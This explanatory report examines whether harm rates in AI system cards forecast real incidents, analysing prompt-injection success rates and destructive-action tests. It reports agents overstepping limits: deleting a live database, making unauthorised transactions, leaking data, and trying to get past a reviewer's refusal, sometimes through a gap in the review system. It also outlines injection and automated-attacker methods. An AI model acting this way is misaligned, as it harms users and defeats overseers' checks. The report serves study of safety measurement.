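# AI agent harm rates in system cards and safety thresholds: relative scores or forecasts of real incidents?

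## What a harm rate measures and what calibration would mean

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the model's safety test results and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's work to understand and reduce the risks of three related models. Developers keep amending the cards after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the web page that collects the company's cards, lists addenda and updates up to the end of October 2026.

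Many of the tests now concern agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as software that lets a language model choose its own tools and act on what they return. Coding agents run commands on a programmer's computer, browser agents navigate websites and fill in forms, and others manage email. Because an agent can do real damage during a test, testers mostly work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with stand-in files, accounts and web pages. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 34 of 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) for agent behavior use one. The testers create a situation in which harm is possible, run the agent many times and count how often the harm occurs. The result appears in the card as a percentage, which a reader can easily take for the chance that the agent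 will do the same thing in real use.

### The parts of the fraction

Every harm rate is a fraction, so its meaning depends on what the testers counted in the numerator and the denominator, and on how they chose the test cases.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. The numerator is usually the number of times the agent obeyed, and the fraction is then called the attack success rate. An agent can obey without causing a loss, since the user or a filter may still stop the action. For destructive actions, in which the agent deletes or overwrites the user's data without being asked to, testers can check the outcome itself. Wang and colleagues use a program that inspects the environment after each session and records, for example, whether the database rows are still there.

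Where no such check exists, a person or another model has to judge what happened, and the judge's mistakes enter the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the effect, in its simplest case, as

measured rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful outcomes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outcomes that it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two systems both fail in half of all cases, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time about each. But it errs in different directions on the two, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. When harms are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 0.1 percent of runs, and the judge catches 90 percent of those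 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The measured rate is then about 1.1 percent, eleven times the true one.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Without that distinction, a deleted scratch file adds as much to the harm rate as a deleted customer database.

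The denominator of a harm rate may be the number of attempts, scenarios, conversation turns, tasks or whole sessions. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for both the share of runs in which a supervisor had to step in and the number of interventions per step. If a supervisor steps in once in each of 5 runs out of 100, and every run has 50 steps, the first formula gives 5 percent and the second 0.1 percent. Testers may also leave some cases out of the denominator. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of attacks that reach an agent through its add-on skills, reports in one table 15 successful attacks among the 62 runs in which the agent finished its task, or 24.2 percent. The same 15 runs are 9.7 percent of all 155 cases.

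Repeated attempts change a rate most of all. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* explains that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers 129 web environments with ten attack attempts in each, and reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did. The gap between two such figures can be large. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks (methods for getting a model to give help that it should refuse), which succeeded on 89 percent and 31 percent of requests. The method with the higher rate had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had one. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 392 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent.

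That formula does not reliably convert one kind of rate into the other, because it assumes the same chance of success on every attempt. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7 percent for one attempt and 63 percent for a hundred, while the formula gives 99 percent for a hundred. Presumably the model fails within a few attempts in some cases and hardly ever in others.

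Harm rates also depend on which cases the testers choose. *SABER* (2026) reports harmful outcomes in 64.6 percent of coding agents' runs, but its testers built the project workspaces to bring out unsafe actions, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the agents cause harm in ordinary use. Developers also choose hard cases on purpose, since easy ones no longer separate good models from better ones. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists one evaluation with "challenging" prompts and another with "representative" ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company built its challenging set around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". For GPT-5.1, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list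 unsafe answers to 29.4 percent of the challenging prompts on harassment, about 400 times the rate in real ChatGPT use, which was 70.4 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns.

### From test rate to incidents

The test rate is the share of evaluation trials in which the agent took the harmful action. The deployment rate is the share of real uses in which a monitor or grader judges that the model did the same. Incident frequency is how often real harm results per unit of real use, so calculating it requires counts of both incidents and uses. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs, though those runs were evaluations, not customer sessions.

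The test rate differs from the other two because of exposure, which is how often real use puts the agent in the situation that the test creates on purpose. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported agent accidents offline, each in one version with the hazard that the report blamed and an otherwise identical control without it. In one of these accidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The software's tests use the live database in the hazard version and a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all the rebuilt accidents, five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. An agent's harm rate in real use therefore depends on how often it encounters such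 hazards.

A chain of four factors links these quantities:

expected incidents = uses × exposure × probability of the harmful act in that situation × probability that nothing stops it

A test usually estimates only the third factor. Multiplying that estimate by exposure gives roughly the deployment rate for that hazard, and multiplying the result by the fourth factor gives the incident frequency.

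Suppose a browser agent has an attack success rate of 1 percent, meaning that it follows the hidden instructions on one in every 100 poisoned pages it reads, and nothing else blocks the attacks. People run 10 million sessions of 20 pages each, so the agent reads 200 million pages. If one page in 100,000 is poisoned, the agent reads 2,000 poisoned pages and is hijacked about 20 times. If one page in 1,000 is poisoned, it reads 200,000 poisoned pages and is hijacked about 2,000 times. The system card would list the same 1 percent in both cases. Adding a safeguard that stops nine in ten hijacks would reduce the totals to about 2 and 200, but the rate for the bare model would still be 1 percent.

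The third factor is accurate only if the attacks in the test are about as strong as those on real pages. Tests that use professional attackers will overstate it where real attackers are less skilled, and tests that use a fixed set of old attacks will understate it once attackers have adapted. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, therefore warns against presenting an attack success rate as a naturally occurring rate of harm.

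Yu and colleagues centre their review on a similar product (failure rate × prevalence × severity) and observe that current safety benchmarks report only the failure rate. They use real figures to show the effect of prevalence. The older model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 19.4 percent of test requests for sexual content and 15.2 percent of those on violence and extremism. But in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual requests were more than seven times as common. Multiplying failure rate by prevalence gives expected failures on sexual content in about 1.2 percent of all queries, and on violence and extremism in about 0.12 percent.

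The longest worked example in Yu and colleagues converts a failure rate into an expected legal cost. A model complies with 0.6 percent of attempts to extract copyrighted text. About 1 percent of queries are such attempts, about 0.2 percent of infringements lead to a lawsuit, a platform with a thousand daily users handles about 3.6 million queries a year, and a typical award is about $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives an expected cost on the order of $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues rightly offer this only as an illustration, since they had no figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright and used the share for all jailbreak attempts instead.

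Tests often leave out the fourth factor by design. OpenAI ran the challenging-prompt evaluations for GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, to see how the model itself behaves. Such safeguards can greatly reduce harm. When Wang and colleagues added a step in which the user confirms the action, their five models caused no harm.

Yu and colleagues cite the objection that multiplying probabilities doesn't suit this kind of risk, because AI failures arise from the interplay of people, software and institutions rather than from parts that fail independently at a fixed rate. They reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers treat such estimates as approximate and use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the factor that contributes most. That use is enough for the chain above. In the browser example, a rough estimate is enough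 to show that the number of poisoned pages matters more than whether the attack success rate is 1 percent or 0.5 percent.

### Three uses of a rate

Someone who only wants to compare two models needs harm rates that rank them correctly. If both models would meet the same users, pages and safeguards, the other factors in the chain are equal and cancel out, so the model with the lower probability of the harmful act causes fewer incidents, whatever the exposure. OpenAI includes earlier models' scores in the GPT-6 Astra card as a guide to relative performance. It says readers should generally not compare these scores with figures in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. More generally, Chouldechova and colleagues state that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and both measure them validly.

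Harm rates measured under different conditions can still show which model is more resistant to attack if the model with the lower rate faced the harder test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 3.1 percent for a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 percent for fifteen attempts on Claude Opus 5. Extra attempts can only help the attacker, so Opus 5 was the more resistant model in this comparison. The ranking may differ on other tests, since *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that different benchmarks rank the same models in contradictory ways.

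A rate can also trigger a decision, such as adding safeguards or withholding a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as an if-then rule: if a measurable sign of risk reaches a set level, a measurable sign of protection must reach a set level too. Such a rule needs a stable measurement. Suppose that a developer will not release a model whose test rate is above 1 percent, and that the model's true rate is 0.8 percent. In about 22 percent of repetitions with 200 trials, chance alone will produce three or more failures, which puts the rate above the limit. Changing the test can also change the result. Within three weeks of publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. A developer that had set a limit for the old versions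 would need to check it against the new ones.

A stable threshold may still be set at the wrong level. Stelling and colleagues want developers to justify each threshold with a risk model showing that the remaining risk stays below the level of harm they have declared tolerable. This requires the third use, forecasting harm, which needs calibration.

### Calibration, direction, correlation and precision

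A predicted harm rate is calibrated if it matches the size of the rate later observed, within a known error. Williams and colleagues measure this error by dividing the larger of the two rates by the smaller, which they call the symmetric multiplicative error. A developer who predicts 10 cases per 100,000 turns and then observes 12 is off by a factor of 1.2. A forecast of 5 against an outcome of 10 is off by a factor of two, as is the reverse. One accurate forecast proves little, but a long run of forecasts within a factor of two would give readers a usable error margin for the next one.

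A developer could make a calibrated forecast by adjusting the raw test rate. For example, if many models in a row had a test rate of 10 percent and a deployment rate of 0.01 percent, the developer could divide the next model's test rate by a thousand. Finding that divisor requires data from real use.

Directional accuracy is a weaker standard, which a test meets if it correctly predicts whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For example, a test might produce 1 case per 100,000 turns for the old model and 2 for the new one, while real use shows 10 and then 40. The test got the direction right, but its figure for the new model is a twentieth of the real rate.

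Forecasts can correlate perfectly with observed rates and still be far too low. If a developer forecasts 1, 10 and 100 cases per 100,000 for three behaviours and then observes 20, 200 and 2,000, the correlation is 1, but every forecast is 20 times too low. In a milder real case, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) between their forecasts and the observed rates, although one forecast was 21 times too low.

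Statistical precision measures only how much a result would vary if the testers drew more cases of the same kind. An agent that obeys the attacker in 3,000 of 100,000 trials has a test rate of 3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.9 to 3.1. If real attacks are cruder and succeed 0.3 percent of the time, the test overstates the danger tenfold, and a million more trials would narrow the interval around 3 percent without correcting the overstatement. In small tests, even the test rate is uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate that after 15 sessions without any harm, the true rate in that test could still be as high as about 20 percent, and after 30 such sessions, about 11 percent.

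## Prompt-injection success rates

To measure an attack success rate, testers must choose the scenarios, the attacks, the number of attempts and which safeguards stay on. Any of these choices can change a model's rate by a factor of ten or more.

### How the tests work

Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary task and hides a hostile instruction in material the agent must read to do it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden order to send internal messages to an outsider. The testers define what the attacker must achieve, such as a data leak or an unauthorised payment. In Anthropic's current browser test, a program inside the test environment checks whether this happened. For Claude Opus 4.5, the company used another of its models as the judge. According to Anthropic, this judge missed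 almost no successful attacks but could count failed ones as successes, so the reported rate may be too high.

Some tests, such as the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART) from the security firm Gray Swan, use a fixed set of attacks. ART draws on an online arena where thousands of people refined attacks against AI models, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models. Using the same attacks on every model makes results easy to compare, but a model that resists them all may still be vulnerable to a new one. In several system cards, including the one for Opus 5, Anthropic warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security".

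Other tests use an adaptive attacker, which revises its attacks after seeing how a model responds. For coding and computer use (operating a computer through its graphical interface), Anthropic uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In the computer-use test, Shade optimises its attacks directly against the test scenarios. In the coding test, Anthropic first trains Shade on the test scenarios with earlier models, then uses it to attack new models.

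The newest model has an advantage in the coding test because the attacker hasn't practised on it. Attacks succeeded 12.71 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the practice models, and 0.31 percent of the time against its successor, Sonnet 5. Anthropic notes that the older model's figure isn't directly comparable for this reason. Some of the apparent fortyfold improvement may come from this advantage.

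Testers also set an attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets in each scenario. Budgets in Anthropic's cards range from 1 to 200. A larger budget raises the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, but it doesn't necessarily raise the share of all attempts that succeed.

Finally, a test may cover the model alone or the model with its safeguards. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect what the agent's tools return and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. Some products also have an auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

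### Results for the Claude models

The Decoder reported attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7 percent after one attempt and 63 percent after a hundred. Both figures come from the Gray Swan benchmark, which also gave 33.6 percent after ten. In the model's system card, Anthropic shows the benchmark results only as two charts, one for hidden instructions alone and one that also includes attacks by the user, such as jailbreaks. The three figures probably belong to the second chart. In the next model's card, Anthropic reports a rate of only 16.5 percent for Opus 4.5 after a hundred attempts with hidden instructions alone. Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors in the meantime, which may explain part of the gap. But 63 percent is probably far too high an estimate of how often hidden instructions alone succeeded, even with a hundred attempts.

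A VentureBeat comparison table also gives the 4.7 percent figure without its context, listing it as the model's single-attempt rate in coding. In Anthropic's own coding test, the rate was 0.3 percent with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, and 0.7 percent without it.

Anthropic reports that no prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, even without safeguards and with 200 attempts per scenario. In computer use with extended thinking, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded without safeguards, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 percent of scenarios. Safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7 and 57.1 percent.

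Anthropic had recently made the computer-use test harder. In the old version, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every attack, even with 200 attempts per scenario. That perfect score left no room to measure improvement, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Against the same model, the new attacker succeeded on 28.0 percent of single attempts and in 78.6 percent of scenarios within 200 attempts, so the earlier perfect score had depended on the attacker being weak.

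In this test, single attempts succeeded less often against Opus 4.6 than against Opus 4.5 (17.8 against 28.0 percent), but after 200 attempts the rate was 78.6 percent for both. Whether the newer model is safer in this setting therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker makes. The sample is also small. Later cards describe 14 computer-use scenarios, and 78.6 percent is 11 out of 14, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 49 to 95 percent.

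The table below shows Claude Opus 4.8's results on different tests, all with thinking switched on. The bug bounty figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, and the others come from its card for Opus 5.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.8 | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live bug bounty, 11 scenarios | Attempts | 0.19% | not given |
| Fixed attack set, 28 scenarios | Success on one attempt | 0.5% | not given |
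| Fixed attack set, 28 scenarios | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% | not given |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Attempts | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.08% |
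| Browser, 129 scenarios | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

The highest per-attempt rate for the bare model is more than 160 times the lowest. Some of this spread comes from the rules of the tests. In the bug bounty, outside experts competed for prizes over one week, and each could submit at most one successful attack per scenario for each model. Failed attempts had no such limit, so more of them meant a lower rate.

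The effect of the safeguards also varies by product. In the browser, auto mode reduced the number of successful attempts from about 406 in 1,290 to one. In computer use, the probes stopped fewer than a third of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and the number of broken scenarios rose by one, presumably by chance. A developer therefore can't assume that safeguards will help one product as much as they helped another.

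VentureBeat quotes a rate of 0.5 percent for the browser with safeguards, taken from the original Opus 4.8 card. The later figure of 0.08 percent is lower because Anthropic had introduced newer safeguards. VentureBeat also points out that other companies don't get these safeguards when they connect to the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API). The published rate of 31.5 percent is more relevant for those companies.

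The browser rates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 can't show which model is more resistant, because Anthropic tested the models differently. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 had a much lower rate, 0.29 percent per attempt. But Anthropic measured it in 389 environments with an automated attacker, while the 129 environments for Opus 4.8 contain attacks by professional testers.

### Opus 5 and the new benchmark

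By mid-2026, Claude models had scored close to the best possible result on ART for several releases, so it was barely useful for telling a new model from an old one. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic announced that it was replacing ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (IPI), built by Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes for AI testing and several developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools. In each, the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. The organisers collected attacks through a competition and selected 1,130 that worked across models.

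On this benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeed 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The new test is better for comparing models because they still sometimes fail it. But the rate now depends partly on how hard the testers chose to make the test. If Opus 5's successors reach zero, the testers will presumably make it harder again, and the published rate will rise without any change in real danger.

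IPI is a fixed set, so Anthropic's warning about such sets applies to it. An attacker who could adapt to Opus 5 would probably succeed more often than 0.2 percent of the time. But the organisers selected attacks that had already worked on several models, and an average attack found on the web may well be weaker. The card gives no way to estimate the sizes of these two opposing biases.

In the browser, 3.70 percent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. With auto mode, no attack succeeded, which led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Other versions of the product run with the probes but without auto mode. Anthropic didn't include that configuration in the test, so there is no published browser rate for the protection used by people who haven't switched on auto mode.

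### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI reports its main results as scores, where higher is better. For GPT-5.6, it tested known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 on these attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 1.000. OpenAI also tested stronger versions of the attacks in search and function calling (the use of other software), where GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 and Sol scored 0.910. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 9 percent of the stronger attacks still worked on Sol.

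These scores can change after publication. VentureBeat quotes a connector score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 from that model's own card, but the GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.5 at 1.000. OpenAI says values may vary slightly because it uses recent versions of older models for comparison. Here the variation would be from 37 failures per thousand attacks to almost none.

The scores and outside tests also differ on which model is safer. On search and function calling, the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.946, better than Sol. But in Anthropic's tests on the IPI benchmark, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4 percent of the time on Terra and 20.0 percent on Sol. The tests use different attacks, and Anthropic ran the OpenAI models through their public services, which may add safeguards. Either difference could explain the reversal, but a customer choosing between the two models would draw opposite conclusions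 from the two cards.

OpenAI has since added results from an automated attacker. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained this model against a group of defending models, rewarding it for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers in a copy of Gray Swan's competition. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human testers. A developer that relied on the human testers would therefore have found less than a sixth as many vulnerable scenarios.

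GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. In the IPI benchmark, single attempts on Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, or 62 times as often, but the two tests cover different threats. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat, whereas IPI hides the instruction in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded more often when its attacks came through tools and outside content. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might succeed more often, even though OpenAI then tested the model in new environments.

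OpenAI says in its system card that the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol. Jailbreaks come from the user, so this doesn't show whether Astra is also better at ignoring hidden instructions from third parties.

Google and Meta publish less about their own models. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Google claimed stronger resistance to injection for Gemini 3 but gave no number. Google's separate safety report described adversarial testing, but not for prompt injection. Meta published rates for LlamaFirewall, a set of filters that developers can place around a model. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, the filters reduced the attack success rate from 17.6 to 1.75 percent. Because this result measures the filters in one setup, a customer can infer little from it about a Meta model in a different product. VentureBeat's comparison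 did not include xAI.

Some rates for Google and Meta models appear in Anthropic's cards instead. In the Sonnet 5 bug bounty, Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 6.66 percent of attempts on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.08 percent on GPT-5.5, and 0.19 percent on both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The attackers didn't know which model they were facing, which makes the comparison fairer. In the IPI results, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate of any non-Anthropic model, at 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons, although Gray Swan co-organised the bounty and outside experts carried out the attacks.

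### Why one probability isn't enough

To use an attack success rate as a forecast, one would need to know how it changes with the number of attempts. If attempts against Opus 4.5 were independent, its 4.7 percent success rate for a single attempt would imply about 38 percent for ten attempts (1 − 0.953¹⁰), slightly above the reported 33.6 percent, and about 99 percent for a hundred, far above the reported 63 percent.

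A simple alternative fits much better. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of the scenarios and no chance in the others. The expected rates are then 4.7 percent for one attempt, 34 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures of easy and hard scenarios would fit too, so 37 percent of the scenarios weren't necessarily immune. But in this mixture, 4.7 percent is an average over the scenarios the testers included, not the rate in any one of them. In real use, the rate per attempt could be anywhere from near zero to near 7.5 percent, depending on what share of the scenarios an agent meets are vulnerable.

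Anthropic reports that prompt-injection attacks on Opus 5 in computer use, with thinking on and no safeguards, succeeded in 0.54 percent of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All of these successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, so the attacker succeeded in about 15 of 200 attempts there and in none of the 2,600 attempts elsewhere. If the chance had been 0.54 percent in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

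The ratio between two models' attack success rates depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. On the IPI benchmark, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 15 times that for Opus 5 after one attempt (3.1 versus 0.2 percent), but only 10 times after 15 attempts (20.0 versus 2.0 percent). The ranking stays the same, so a customer could still use the benchmark to choose the more resistant model, but not to predict how many times fewer hijacks that choice would bring.

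The variation between scenarios matters especially when many agents read the same page. Anthropic notes that a single hostile text on a public website can compromise any agent that processes it. If every attack has a 0.2 percent chance of success each time, about 20 of the 10,000 agents that read a poisoned page will obey it. But the average would also be 0.2 percent if one poisoned page in 500 hijacked all 10,000 agents and the others hijacked none. An operator would have to prepare very differently for the two cases, although the system card would show the same rate.

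### What zero successes can rule out

With auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios, but the true success rate could be above zero. If attackers could break a share p of all such scenarios, the chance of finding no successes in an independent sample of 129 would be (1 − p)¹²⁹, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 2.3 percent. At 95 percent confidence, therefore, attackers might break up to about one scenario in 43 under the same test conditions.

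Treating all 1,290 attempts (ten per scenario) as independent would give an upper limit of 0.23 percent. But the computer-use results show that attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so nine more attempts on one website provide much less information than nine more websites would.

The limit of 2.3 percent also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the ones that matter. Anthropic curated them and made sure the agent would always see the attack. The limit therefore applies to similar environments with attacks of the same strength. It doesn't cover a better attacker, as Opus 4.5's jump from zero to 28.0 percent in computer use shows. A zero also doesn't carry over to later models. Opus 4.6 had a coding rate of zero, but Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios in later tests.

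### How common real attacks are

All of these rates assume that an attack takes place. The testers plant a hostile instruction in every scenario and, in the browser tests, count only the instructions that the agent sees. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided the number of successful injections by the number the model viewed, because some models never reached the relevant part of a page. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents encounter hostile instructions in use, which made a hundredfold difference to the number of hijacks in the earlier browser example.

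The injection sections of the cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 don't include how often injection attempts occur in real use, and neither do the OpenAI results discussed here. Without that frequency, nobody outside the companies can convert the published success rates into even a rough estimate of expected hijacks per million sessions.

Anthropic probably has some of the data it would need. Its probes inspect what tools return in many of its products. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports that new browser safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in production traffic as the old ones, so it checks how its detectors behave in real use. The new safeguards also let slightly more attacks through, which succeeded in 0.77 percent of scenarios, up from 0.26 percent. The company could publish how often the probes flag something.

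But if attacks are rare, most of the flags could be false alarms, as with the judges of rare harms. The company would have to review a sample of the flagged pages by hand to estimate how many contain real attacks. It would also need another way to find the attacks that the detector missed, which may be the ones most likely to work.

A forecast also depends on the skill of real attackers. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than real attacks, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system and could be detected if they try repeatedly. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic adds that success rates in real deployments "would likely be lower" than in its computer-use test. This seems plausible for most attackers, but neither card gives evidence from real attacks to support it.

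One OpenAI experiment suggests that a skilled attacker can get around the lack of access. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office, and a simulated copy to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. The experiment covered only one system, and OpenAI supplied the description and the copy, but an outsider who can buy or imitate the same product could practise in much the same way without alerting the target. An attacker who posts one text on a public page also gets an attempt at every agent that reads it, without approaching any user twice.

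## Destructive-action rates in constructed tests

An agent can destroy a user's data even when nobody is attacking it. For example, a coding agent asked to clean a folder may delete files that the programmer still needs. Developers and outside researchers test for such mistakes in different ways, but all report a percentage of harmful outcomes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the percentages range from zero to more than 50%.

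### Conflicting edits in a coding task

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that models for Codex, its coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI then built an evaluation to check that the model preserved the user's changes. Because this test closely resembles the training, a better score is weaker evidence that the model avoids other mistakes, such as running an overly broad deletion command.

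The test doesn't measure how often users and agents make conflicting edits in ordinary programming. The product's standard protections don't help much with such conflicts. By default, Codex can edit files only in the current workspace, which protects the rest of the computer but not the project that the user and the agent are both editing.

For the next models, OpenAI changed the agent's instructions as well as its training. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a prompt to the command-line version of Codex telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious prompting and trained the models to avoid overwriting data without such prompts. Differences between the published scores of GPT-5.6 and earlier models may therefore reflect the change in prompting as well as differences between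 the models.

OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-5.6. The avoidance-only score measures whether the agent left the user's data alone, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. The combined metric also requires the agent to complete the task. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance and matched it on the combined metric. Sol must therefore have finished a slightly larger share of the tasks in which it overwrote nothing.

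The combined metric doesn't show the small decline in safety, and readers can't calculate a rate of destruction from it. An agent that scores 80 percent may have overwritten data in all the remaining tasks, or it may have overwritten nothing and failed to finish them. In separate evaluations of coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, although it still rarely did so. This finding is consistent with the decline in the avoidance-only score.

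### Asking before acting

An agent can avoid many mistakes by asking the user first. OpenAI trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. Developers can adapt part of this policy to their own products. The GPT-5.6 card includes an evaluation of how well the models follow the policy when they operate a computer.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with and without the policy. The agents worked in realistic office software, including email, messaging, project management and sales applications. The testers deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. The table below shows some of the results.

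| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

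Without the policy, Astra did better than Sol in every row. But users get the policy by default, and with it neither model took a destructive action, so the test doesn't distinguish them on that harm. Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. A customer who took the first ratio as a forecast would expect about twice the relative benefit from choosing Astra as was measured under default settings.

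The percentages in the table also have different denominators. If every row covered the same tasks, the overall rate couldn't be lower than the rate for any single harm, yet Sol's overall rate is 18.8 percent and its rate for unauthorised transactions is 38.0 percent. OpenAI must have calculated the rate for each harm over its own set of tasks. The table doesn't give the sizes of these sets, which are most important for interpreting the zeros. If the destructive-action set had 200 tasks, for example, Sol's 2.9 percent would be about six cases, and a model with a true rate of 1.5 percent could still have scored zero by chance.

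OpenAI also tests what an agent does after being blocked. In one evaluation, a second model that reviews risky commands has just refused the agent's request. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Sol usually retried a similar command, but in 0.3 percent of all runs it exploited a gap in the review system. Its published rate would be about 17 times lower if OpenAI counted only these exploits.

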